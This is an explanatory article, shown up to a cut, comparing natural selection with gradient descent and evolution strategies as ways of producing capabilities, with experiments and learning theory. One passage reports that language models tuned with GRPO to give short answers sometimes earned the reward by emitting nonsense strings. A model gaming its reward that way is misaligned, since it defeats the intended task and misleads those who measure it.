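# Whether gradient-based training can reproduce capabilities that biological evolution produced

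## The question and the two processes it compares

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Over hundreds of millions of years it produced nervous systems, and with them the abilities of animals and people. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of an artificial neural network (the numbers that determine its behaviour) step by step, in the direction that most reduces its measured error. It produced nearly all of today's leading AI systems. The idea of artificial neural networks came partly from biology. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts laid the foundation for them in 1943 while trying to describe how the human nervous system works.

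Researchers disagree about whether gradient-based training can produce the capabilities that evolution did. People and neural networks learn in different ways. Buckman writes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that some researchers take these differences as proof that gradient-based training cannot reach human-level intelligence, some look to biology for ways to close the gaps, and many dismiss the comparison as irrelevant.

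### Natural selection

Daphne Major is an islet of less than 40 hectares in the Galápagos. Its medium ground finches have short, blunt beaks and eat small, soft seeds, according to *Every inch a finch*, a commentary on the island's birds. Beak size varies from bird to bird, and young finches tend to resemble their parents. A long drought in 1976 and 1977 shifted the vegetation towards plants with large, tough-shelled seeds, which only birds with unusually powerful beaks could eat. *Fluctuating selection*, a review of evolution in variable environments, reports that beak depth increased by about 2.6 percent a year (26.1 kilodarwins) between 1976 and 1978. Heavy rain in 1983 brought the small seeds back. Within a few years beaks had returned roughly to their old size, changing at about a third of the speed of the earlier increase.

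The birds varied, the variation was inherited, and it affected how many young each bird left. A population that meets these three conditions will change, but only to suit its current environment. *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* reports that past beak measurements on Daphne Major account for only about 14 percent of the variation in later ones, largely because nobody can forecast the droughts.

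A finch passes on its genome, the full sequence of its DNA. Development, the process that turns a genome into a working body, determines much that the genome leaves open. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, give the example of blood vessels. These grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, rather than in positions specified gene by gene. The human genome also holds far less information than a full wiring diagram of the brain, so it must carry rules for wiring instead. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this limit on information the genomic bottleneck. Whatever an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, except what others pick up from it.

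### Gradient-based training

Karpathy's *microgpt* explains, line by line, a 200-line program that may be the smallest complete example of the other process, gradient-based training. The program trains a model with 4,192 parameters, initially random, on about 32,000 first names. Given the opening letters of a name, the model computes a probability for each of 27 possible next symbols (the 26 letters and an end-of-name marker). The loss, which measures error, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that comes next in the name. Giving all 27 symbols equal probability produces a loss of ln 27, about 3.3, and a perfect prediction produces a loss of 0.

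To lower the loss, the program uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter were raised slightly on its own. In Karpathy's example, L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so L = 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4. The gradient for b is 2. Reducing L therefore means lowering both, and lowering a by twice as much. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients for all 4,192 parameters in one pass. The program then subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from its parameter, using a refinement called Adam to adapt the step sizes. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss is near 2.37. The typical probability on the right symbol has risen from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11, and the model generates plausible invented names such as "vialan" and "keylen".

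Large language models are trained with the same loop on a much larger scale. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, a model learns to predict a large body of data, mostly text, images, code and recordings made by people. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete case, a pair of openly published Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first version learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and the new version continued training on another 2 to 4 trillion, which also included images and sound. Researchers measure the computation used in such runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

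Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, does not guarantee that it will follow an instruction. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same algorithm on selected examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of from examples to copy. A reward function scores each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. All these phases use gradients. Engineers can also train networks without gradients by using evolution strategies, algorithms that improve a network by randomly changing its parameters and selecting based on the results.

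### Three separate questions

Arguments about evolution and AI often conflate three separate questions. The first, about capability, is whether gradient-based training can reach the capabilities that evolution reached. Capability here means what a system can do, measured by its performance on tasks, regardless of how it works internally. The second, about history, is whether training must go through something like evolution's long course to get there. The third, about mechanism, is whether a trained network must end up working as a brain does, with similar representations (the patterns of internal activity by which a network or brain encodes something). Mechanism here means the internal process or structure by which a system achieves a capability.

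Aircraft reproduce birds' capability for flight without reproducing their evolutionary history or their flapping. Zador points out that a plane outdoes a bird in speed, height and cargo, but cannot dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He argues that what people call general intelligence is just as specialised, and fits human capacities so closely that only a machine structured like a brain will match it. On this view, whether a machine can reproduce the capability depends on whether it reproduces the mechanism. The argument is stronger when the capability is described more narrowly, because many mechanisms allow flight but fewer allow catching mice in silence.

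In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes observes that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds without running an evolution-like search, and he expects the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do the same. They might write a learning algorithm that shares some principles with the brain's. This would reproduce the capability by partly the same mechanism, but without the evolutionary history.

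### Two loops in biology, three in AI

Zador describes animals as the product of two nested processes. The outer loop is a slow process that shapes a learner, and the inner loop is the fast learning that the learner does. In animals, the outer loop is evolution and the inner loop is learning within a single lifetime. Engineers sometimes build this arrangement deliberately. In *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*, a slow optimisation tunes the network's parameters over a large range of tasks so that the network can learn any one task quickly and well while those parameters stay fixed.

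A modern language model involves three timescales. Researchers change the designs over years, training adjusts the parameters over weeks or months, and the trained model adapts to the instructions and examples in its prompt over seconds or hours. This last process, called in-context learning, leaves the parameters unchanged. These three levels can be matched to biology's two in more than one way, and the main rival mappings differ in which pair they use.

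| In AI | Buckman | Kaznatcheev and Kording |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers revise designs | no counterpart | evolution |
| Training adjusts parameters | evolution | development, including learning in life |
| The trained model responds to a prompt | learning in life | behaviour of the developed organism |

### Training as evolution

Buckman starts with four contrasts between neural networks and people. Networks are trained first and used later, while people don't seem to have separate phases. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever encounters; the data gap is the difference between how much language a child needs and how much a language model is trained on. People can learn a skill from one explanation or a handful of examples, while fine-tuning needs a large dataset. Training a network on a new skill can also wreck an old one, whereas human skills mostly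 fade slowly.

Buckman argues that all four contrasts shrink if training corresponds to evolution. Both processes slowly compress an enormous body of experience into a lasting store, DNA or parameters, and both can lose old abilities along the way. On this view, learning in the usual sense happens in the prompt, quickly and from little data. Someone who accepts this should compare a model's trillions of training tokens with the experience of all a child's ancestors, and judge how fast the model learns by what it does with a few examples in its prompt.

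The mapping also yields a prediction, which Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. Natural selection favours fixed traits when the environment is stable, and flexible ones when it changes and gives reliable cues. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, grows a protective helmet and tail spine only when it detects chemicals that predators release. Ku and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on two tasks. In one, the network saw ten points from a wave and predicted another point. In the other, it saw two labelled handwritten characters and labelled another image. The researchers varied how quickly the right answers changed during training and how reliable the examples were. They then gave the networks prompts that contradicted their training, to see whether their answers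 would follow the prompt or the training.

The networks mostly answered from their parameters in stable conditions and followed the prompt in changing conditions with reliable examples. The exception was the character task with perfectly reliable examples, where the networks kept using the prompt even though the labels never changed. Evolutionary theory predicts that a stable environment will remove flexibility, because flexibility takes resources to maintain. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no extra resources to stay flexible, or that the alternative, storing the labels of 1,623 kinds of character, is too hard to learn. The experiment is good evidence that networks divide work between slow and fast learning much as organisms do, but weaker evidence that the slow part corresponds to evolution in particular, since a person's long-term and working memory might divide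 the work in a similar way.

Buckman concedes two weak points. Large models already have more parameters than the human genome has room for, and a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* presses the second point. It argues that people learn something like 99.9 percent of what they know, in the sense of their synaptic strengths, during their lives, whereas a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and very little from the prompt. Apertus 1.5, for example, accepts 262,144 tokens at a time, while its first pretraining run alone used about 57 million times as many. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, use 100 million tokens as a stand-in for the language a child meets by the age of ten. By that measure, the longest prompt Apertus 1.5 accepts is about a quarter of one percent of the language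 a child meets by that age.

Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), objects to the structure of the analogy. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation before evolution takes one step. What the brain learned is then lost at death, except for what human culture preserves. Pretraining has no such loss because each update builds on the one before. Pope considers learning within a lifetime a more informative comparison than evolution for understanding how a learner acquires its values.

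### Training as a lifetime

Kaznatcheev and Kording compare evolution to change across the research field, a level above the training of any one model. They treat the papers at each year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as a generation. Algorithms vary, new ones inherit traits from old ones, and some traits spread while others disappear. The written description of an algorithm corresponds roughly to the genome, and development covers every step from that description to a working model, including training. Byrnes proposes nearly the same correspondence, with the code as the genome and training as learning within a lifetime, but refuses to call the change in algorithms evolution because engineers design them deliberately.

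Kaznatcheev and Kording accept that new designs are not random, but reply that new traits in biology are not random either, because development turns random genetic changes into coordinated bodily ones. They offer a parallel from their own careers. In 2002, Kording had to write separate code for the loss and its gradient, and any mismatch could ruin the model. In 2022, Kaznatcheev wrote only the loss, and software derived the gradient. A researcher can now change one part without breaking the other, so more experiments work.

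On this view, a model receives information from both its training data and the field's record of what has worked. The record supplies the model's prior (also called inductive bias), which is whatever is built into its structure, starting state or learning rule before it sees the data. Anyone who accepts this mapping should read the data gap as a sign that today's networks start with a poorer prior than a child does, and should look to better designs to close it. However, CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, points out that natural selection is simple but the learning rules it built into brains may be very complex. The success of natural selection therefore does not guarantee that a rule as simple as gradient descent will suffice.

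The comparison between a network's training and an animal's lifetime fails at both the start and the end. A network starts with random parameters, while a colt can walk within hours of birth. A language model can train on trillions of words, far more than any child encounters. Kaznatcheev and Kording also call their account qualitative. They have not identified what corresponds to genes, or settled whether it is papers or scientists that evolve.

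Zador does not choose between the two mappings. Training a network has to accomplish what both evolution and individual learning do in animals, so "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well, or as badly, as "supervised learning". If so, training should be expected to need a lot of data, because a single loop is replacing two.

Kotar and Tuckute tried adding the missing outer loop. They trained a model of 124 million parameters on about 3 billion words, deleted the weakest fifth of its connections, kept only the sign of the others and trained it again. After six rounds, a quarter of the connections remained. A new model with this sparse wiring plan then learned from 100 million tokens of different text and predicted text better than a fully connected model trained on the same data. A model with a random plan of equal sparsity did worse than both. A compact inheritance can therefore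 speed up later learning. But the plan came from gradient descent on forty times as much text, so the experiment still needed a large amount of data and used most of it in the outer loop.

The boundary between the loops may be a design choice. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats pretraining as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. It attributes the split between training and use to engineers stopping the transfer of knowledge from the fast level to the slow one. A system that continued this transfer would keep changing its parameters as it worked, and neither mapping, as it stands, covers such a system.

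## How natural selection and gradient descent search, and what each can learn

Natural selection filters random changes, while gradient descent calculates each change in advance. This difference affects how fast each process works and may affect which problems it can solve.

### One step of each process

Karpathy's small example, L = ab + a with a = 2 and b = 3, can illustrate both natural selection and gradient descent. Here L is a loss, so lower is better. It starts at 8.

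One round of mutation and selection begins with a random change. Suppose a rises by 0.01 and b falls by 0.03. The mutant's loss is about 7.980, slightly lower than its parent's. The mutant survives even though a moved the wrong way, because selection acts on the whole mutant and not on each parameter. If the loss had risen, the mutant would have died out and the parent would have remained.

Gradient descent changes a and b in proportion to their gradients, which are 4 and 2. A step of the same length as the mutation lowers a by about 0.028 and b by about 0.014, and the loss drops to about 7.859, an improvement seven times as large as the mutation's. Finding the gradients requires backpropagation, which typically takes about twice as much computation as the loss itself, however many parameters the network has.

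### Selection as noisy gradient descent

These two procedures look unrelated, but Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of selection is gradient descent on average. Their scheme involves a single network with loss U. Each round adds a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss falls, the network keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, the network keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. When the mutations are very small, the average change in the parameters per round is

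−(βσ²/2) ∇U,

where ∇U is the gradient. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Any single run also wanders at random around that average path.

The proof relies on the fact that every possible mutation has an equally likely mirror image, which changes each parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction. If one of the pair lowers the loss slightly, the other raises it by almost exactly as much. Selection always keeps the helpful one and keeps the harmful one a little less often, so the pair produces a small net movement toward lower loss. Pairs that leave the loss unchanged cancel out, because selection keeps both mutations equally often. After averaging over all pairs, only movement along the gradient remains.

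Under the strictest selection, which rejects every harmful mutation, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues also found the same correspondence in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of ordinary size.

The proof covers one network that accepts or rejects changes to its parameters. It does not extend to populations whose members exchange material, or to mutations that rewire the network. Whitelam and colleagues compare the proof to those showing that a large enough network can represent any smooth function, which establish what a method can do but not how to solve a particular problem. Two processes can also follow the same path on average at very different speeds.

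### The cost of searching blind

A simple problem shows how different the speeds can be. A network has d parameters, and its loss is R², where R is the distance from the current parameters to some target. The gradient points directly away from the target and has length 2R, so for any d, one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1/2 lands exactly on the target.

A random mutation mostly goes sideways. It moves the network towards the target by σz, where z is a random number from the standard bell curve, and sideways by about σ√d. The sideways movement adds about σ²d/(2R) to the distance. The net gain is therefore

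σz − σ²d/(2R),

and the mutation survives only if this is positive. Very small mutations gain almost nothing, and large ones nearly always fail. If σ = sR/d, the expected gain per trial is

(R/d) × [s φ(s/2) − (s²/2)(1 − Φ(s/2))],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The bracket reaches its maximum of about 0.202 when s is about 1.22. At best, then, blind mutation closes about 0.2/d of the remaining distance per trial, and about 27 percent of the mutations survive. The formula from Whitelam and colleagues would give 0.49/d for mutations of this size. The curvature of the bowl, which their limit of tiny mutations leaves out, removes more than half of that.

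Halving the distance takes about 3.4d trials. For 1,000 parameters that is 3,400 trials, and for 7 billion parameters it is about 24 billion.

This problem favors gradient descent because the gradient points along the line to the target. In a long, narrow valley, the gradient points mostly across the valley, so gradient descent also needs many steps. A population can also run many trials at once, and evolution ran a great many. But the factor of d has a general cause, which is that each trial produces one number, the mutant's score, while backpropagation produces d numbers, one for each parameter.

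### Evolution strategies at language-model scale

Evolution strategies get more out of each trial by using the scores of all the mutants, including the bad ones. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the standard estimate of the gradient as

(1/(σN)) × Σ f(μ + σvᵢ) vᵢ,

where μ is the current set of parameters, N is the number of mutants, vᵢ is the random direction of mutant i, and f is its score, or fitness. The sum weights each direction by the score it earned. Nobody has to differentiate f. The formula estimates the slope of the average score in a small cloud around μ, and this average is smooth even where f itself jumps.

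Until recently, researchers used this method on networks with a few million parameters at most, often with 10,000 or more mutants per round. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and only 30 mutants per round, although the calculation above suggests that the method would be hopeless at that size. They tuned the models for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950, as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

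| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

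Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same number of training evaluations, and evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth of them to match the reinforcement learning result. This was even though the researchers used one group of settings for every evolution-strategies run and searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run. In another test, they rewarded a model only for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the researchers added a penalty for straying from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this even without the penalty.

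Later work found a smaller advantage for evolution strategies. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four, but only by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. After 100 rounds, they were still behind on chemistry, 68.1 percent to 74.9. The large margins on Countdown in the earlier study probably depended partly on its models and settings. Both studies support the idea that random perturbation can compete with gradients in fine-tuning.

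### Why thirty mutants are enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains how random mutations can move a network along the reward gradient. Each mutant's random direction has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. A mutant that leans uphill in reward tends to score above average and get a positive weight, while one that leans downhill tends to get a negative weight, which reverses its direction. The parts along the gradient therefore add up. In the simplest version of the model, each update moves the network an expected distance α (the step size) up the gradient, regardless of the number of parameters or mutants.

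The parts of the mutations at right angles to the useful direction have no consistent pattern, so they partly cancel. What remains moves the network about α√(d/N) in irrelevant directions, where α is the distance it moves in the useful direction, d is the number of parameters and N is the number of mutants. With 7 billion parameters and 30 mutants, the network moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

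This useless movement lowers the reward only in directions where the reward curves downward. The expected loss of reward per update is α²/(2N) times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. In the bowl example, every direction curves equally, so the sum grows in proportion to d. But Hoy and colleagues argue that most directions around a pretrained language model are almost flat, so the network can drift far along them with little effect on the task. The total curvature then limits the search, and the number of parameters matters much less.

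If the drift is a random walk, the squared distance from the starting point should be α²dT/N after T rounds. With the settings that Hoy and colleagues used (d = 4 billion parameters, N = 30 mutants and α = 0.00075), this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO reached similar accuracy at distances of 1.00 and 1.84. The drift may also harm other abilities. After training on the four tasks in turn, the model tuned with evolution strategies fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3. However, the model tuned with evolution strategies did better than the GRPO model on a test of following instructions.

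Dailey and colleagues also found that this method, unlike natural selection, can keep improving the parent even when every mutant does worse than it. Partway through training, this was usually true of all 30 mutants, both with 7-billion-parameter language models on Sudoku and Countdown and with a 60,000-parameter image classifier. In a space with so many dimensions, random changes of a given strength all have almost the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount, and the remaining differences in their scores still reflect the gradient. With smaller mutations, some mutants did beat the parent, but training was slower because tiny irregularities in the scores obscured the differences between mutants.

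A rule that kept the parent unless some mutant beat it would stall here. Even moving in the direction of the best of the 30 mutants, scaled down to a normal step, worked less well than the weighted average. Dailey and colleagues call the mechanism a paradigm shift in optimisation and distinguish it from gradient descent, but in their own analysis the improvement comes from movement along the gradient. The success of evolution strategies on language models is therefore better evidence that a noisy gradient estimate can suffice than that survival of the fittest can.

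*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) reports that one perturbation per step is enough when the reward measures the probability that the model gives to the right answer, while training on right-or-wrong scores has often needed about 30. Cho and Han attribute much of the difference to the design and scaling of the reward. If only two perturbed models are scored as right or wrong, both may get the same score, and comparing them then provides no information.

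*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable in a billion dimensions, because a random direction is almost at right angles to any useful one. It proposes searching instead in a small space built from directions that gradient descent has already found useful. The premise about random directions agrees with the ratio of 15,000 to 1. The conclusion is too strong as a general claim, since it conflicts with the results of both Qiu and Hoy, but it would hold wherever the irrelevant directions were not flat.

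### What pretraining had already done

All of these fine-tuning experiments start with a model that gradient descent has already pretrained. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) had found that searching a much smaller space can fine-tune a pretrained model about as well as searching over all its parameters. Pretraining seems to leave the model close to many useful skills.

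In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested how close better solutions lie to a pretrained model's parameters. They added random noise to the parameters and counted how often performance on a task improved. Improvements were rare around small models and became steadily more common as the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The noise usually produced specialists, better at one task and worse at others. Then, instead of training the models further, Gan and Isola tried 5,000 random changes to the parameters, kept the 50 best versions and had them vote on each answer. This was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. Around an untrained network, good solutions were so rare that finding them took a step-by-step method such as gradient descent.

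Researchers disagree about how much real skill these random changes create. Gan and Isola report that part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search on grade-school mathematics problems, which tried 300 random changes per model, selected the best 20 and tested them on new problems. It found lasting improvements in 12 of 18 models, and on average only a fifth of the selected changes still helped. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the parameters alone and added a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this worked as well as changing the parameters, or better. They conclude that varied answers, selection and voting can explain the gains without any hidden experts among the nearby parameters. On either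 account, the search mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

A fairer test of evolution would train a model from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues did this with a small language model that uses only integer arithmetic. They built each mutation from two thin matrices, which reduced the computation needed and sped up training about a hundredfold for billion-parameter models with large populations. This allowed populations of up to 1,048,576. The integer model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with plain gradient descent.

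This shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model, but not that they do so as well as gradients do in practice. The two networks had different designs, and the comparison used plain gradient descent instead of a newer method such as Adam. Both errors are also high. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes gives an error of 8 bits per byte, and good language models get below 1. Sarkar and colleagues also found that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, required large populations. So far the evidence fits the pattern that the bowl example suggests, in which blind search takes a lot of compute from a random start but little once gradient descent has done most of the training.

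### What selection can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of evolution to study whether a process can ever reach a solution, which is a separate question from how fast it does so. In the model, as defined in *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010), an organism carries a function r that responds to each circumstance x with +1 or −1. For instance, r might determine whether a cell makes a certain protein, given the levels of n other proteins. An ideal function f gives the most beneficial response in every circumstance. The organism's performance is the average of f(x)r(x), which equals 1 minus twice its error rate. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that responds at random scores 0.

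In each generation, r can mutate into a limited set of neighbours, and r and its neighbours face a sample of circumstances. If any neighbours beat r by more than a fixed tolerance, one of them becomes the next r. Otherwise, the next r is either a neighbour that performs about as well or r itself. A class of functions is evolvable if this procedure reaches a performance of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε, from any starting point and for any ideal function in the class. The number of generations, neighbours and sampled circumstances may grow only polynomially with n and 1/ε, so they can grow like n² or n³ but can't double with each additional input.

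Vitaly Feldman connected this model to an older one from the theory of machine learning. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the older model, in which the learner can only make statistical queries and cannot see individual examples. Each query returns the average of some property over all the examples and their labels, correct to within a small tolerance. A correlational query is a more restricted kind that returns only how well a proposed function agrees with the target on average.

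In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) explains that his earlier proofs established that the classes evolvable in Valiant's original model are exactly those learnable from correlational queries. Evolvable classes are learnable this way because selection depends on each mutant's average performance, which is the answer to a correlational query. The converse is harder to prove, and requires showing that a suitable system of mutations can carry out any learning procedure built from these queries. The result depends on how the model measures performance, and more classes become evolvable with graded responses and a measure such as squared error.

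The restriction to correlational queries matters in some cases. Reyzin reports that correlational queries are as powerful as general statistical queries when the learner faces one known distribution of circumstances, but weaker when the same learner must handle every possible distribution. In the second case, a learner using general statistical queries can learn rules that separate two groups with a straight boundary, while a learner limited to correlational queries cannot.

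### Parity, the standard example beyond reach

Neither kind of query is enough to learn parity functions efficiently. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of its n input bits is odd or even. Suppose the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3, and a mutant uses bits 1, 2 and 3. The mutant's answer is wrong whenever bit 2 is a one, which is half the time when all inputs are equally likely, so its performance is 0. Every other wrong subset also scores 0, so a nearly right mutant has no advantage over one that uses entirely the wrong bits, and there is no slope to follow. With 50 bits there are about 10^15 subsets to try.

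A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each example gives one equation about which of the 50 bits belong to the hidden subset, and a little more than 50 examples are usually enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations.

It is less clear how much this limits evolution in practice. Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian (2020), in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs*, note that statistical queries can learn virtually every class known to be learnable from examples, with parities the notable exception. Reyzin lists several richer classes that statistical queries cannot learn efficiently, such as general decision trees, but no efficient method of learning those from examples is known either. The limit also applies only to functions that selection builds directly. Although selection worked with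 average scores, it produced people, who can work with individual examples and solve parity puzzles with pencil and paper.

### What gradient descent can learn

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, computes each gradient as an average over a small batch of examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that whether this averaging subjects SGD to the same barrier depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, the size of the rounding steps in the gradient.

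- For any batch size, SGD can simulate any learner that uses statistical queries, given a suitable network and fine enough rounding for that learner's tolerance.
- If ρ is less than 1/(8b), SGD can simulate any learner that works from examples, including one that learns parities by Gaussian elimination.
- If the batch is large and the rounding coarse, so that bρ² exceeds a certain logarithmic bound, SGD can do no more than statistical queries can.

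The second condition requires rounding steps smaller than 1/8,000, or about 13 bits of precision, for a batch of 1,000 examples, and about 23 bits for a batch of a million. The requirement grows slowly with batch size, but deep learning often uses low precision to save time, and Abbe and colleagues point out that this can make the third case relevant.

The proof recovers a single example from averages. Suppose the learner queries what fraction of the batch has a one in a certain position. The true answer is a whole number divided by the batch size b, so a precise enough gradient reveals the exact count. The learner can then query how many examples begin with a certain string of bits, lengthen the string until only one example in the batch fits, and read off the rest of that example. Once it has enough examples, it can run any algorithm on them.

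Together with Feldman's theorem, this answers one version of the question about capability. For every class of functions evolvable in Valiant's model, some network can learn the class by SGD with only polynomially more resources. With enough precision, SGD can also learn some functions, such as parities, that cannot evolve efficiently in this model.

### What the theorems leave open

The networks in these proofs are unlike the ones that engineers train. Abbe and colleagues construct each network so that the gradients of certain parameters hold the answers to the learner's queries and other parts of the network carry out the learner's calculations. In effect, they write a program as a network and use SGD to run it. The theorem therefore shows that some network can learn the class, but gives little evidence about whether an ordinary transformer with random starting parameters would. Someone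 has to design the network, and for a hard problem that may be most of the work. The equivalence also relies partly on the prior rather than on the training rule alone, and in animals evolution supplies that prior.

Valiant's model simplifies evolution just as heavily, with one organism per generation and one fixed ideal function. Real populations mix genes from two parents, so one descendant can inherit useful mutations from different lines. Their environment includes predators, parasites and competitors that evolve in response.

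The fixed target is the easiest of these simplifications to relax. Kanade and colleagues proved that any class evolvable in the original model remains evolvable when the ideal function drifts slowly, and that the organism can then stay close to the ideal indefinitely. For simple linear rules under a symmetric distribution of circumstances, it can tolerate a drift per generation proportional to ε/n. But the proof covers only gradual drift. It does not cover a rival that changes because the organism has changed, or droughts like those on Daphne Major, which could reverse the direction of selection on beaks within a few years. The theorems therefore rule out one simple argument against gradient descent, but they do not show that it can do everything that evolution did.

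### What selection can act on and a gradient cannot

Natural selection needs only a score for the finished design, whereas backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of smooth calculations from each parameter to the loss. Many things that evolution changed have no such chain. An animal's pairs of legs and a network's layers come in whole numbers, so there is no slope between one design and the next. A learning rule poses a similar problem, because its effect appears only after a lot of learning.

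One example is the integer-only language model of Sarkar and colleagues, whose parameters must be whole numbers and so cannot change by tiny amounts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes another, an objective that compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to a separate question about whether it knows. Standard backpropagation does not connect the two answers because the model processes the questions as independent inputs, but evolution strategies need only the combined score.

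*Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov, 2025) compares the two methods in a system closer to biology, a classifier made of molecules that bind to one another in pairs. The bond strengths serve as the network's parameters. In a simulation, the researchers mutated all the bonds at random, kept the best variant and repeated this for 400 generations. The mixture learned to distinguish three kinds of chemical input, even with 20 percent noise, and its performance closely tracked that of the same system trained by gradient descent. Both methods work in a computer because the equations are available. In a test tube, gradient descent would need the strength of every bond, while selection would need only a measurement of the output. The researchers propose using selection on real DNA, by copying the strands with random errors and selecting the best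 mixture, but have so far reported only simulations.

Gradient descent can sometimes find solutions indirectly when it cannot reach them directly. Reinforcement learning, for example, can use gradients even when the reward is not differentiable, because it adjusts the probabilities of sampled answers. Evolution strategies work similarly, but they randomize the parameters instead of the answers. Engineers can also sometimes replace a choice between two designs with a mixture of both, and use gradient descent to adjust the proportions.

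Another solution is to combine the two processes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs. The user provides a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. A language model reads some earlier programs and their scores, then proposes changes. The system runs and scores the new versions and keeps a varied collection of good ones as parents for later rounds. It found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method. It also sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models.

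The method uses selection because a program either contains a line of code or does not, which leaves no gradient to follow. The language model that proposes the mutations was trained by gradient descent on human code, and it learned what a sensible change looks like. Its mutations are therefore far from random, and the search avoids most of the wasted trials in the bowl example. However, the method depends on a reliable automatic score, which evolution gets from the organism's environment without anyone designing it.

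## How much computation evolution used and how much must be repeated

Natural selection produced human minds without foresight, so many writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce something as capable.

### The argument that minds already exist

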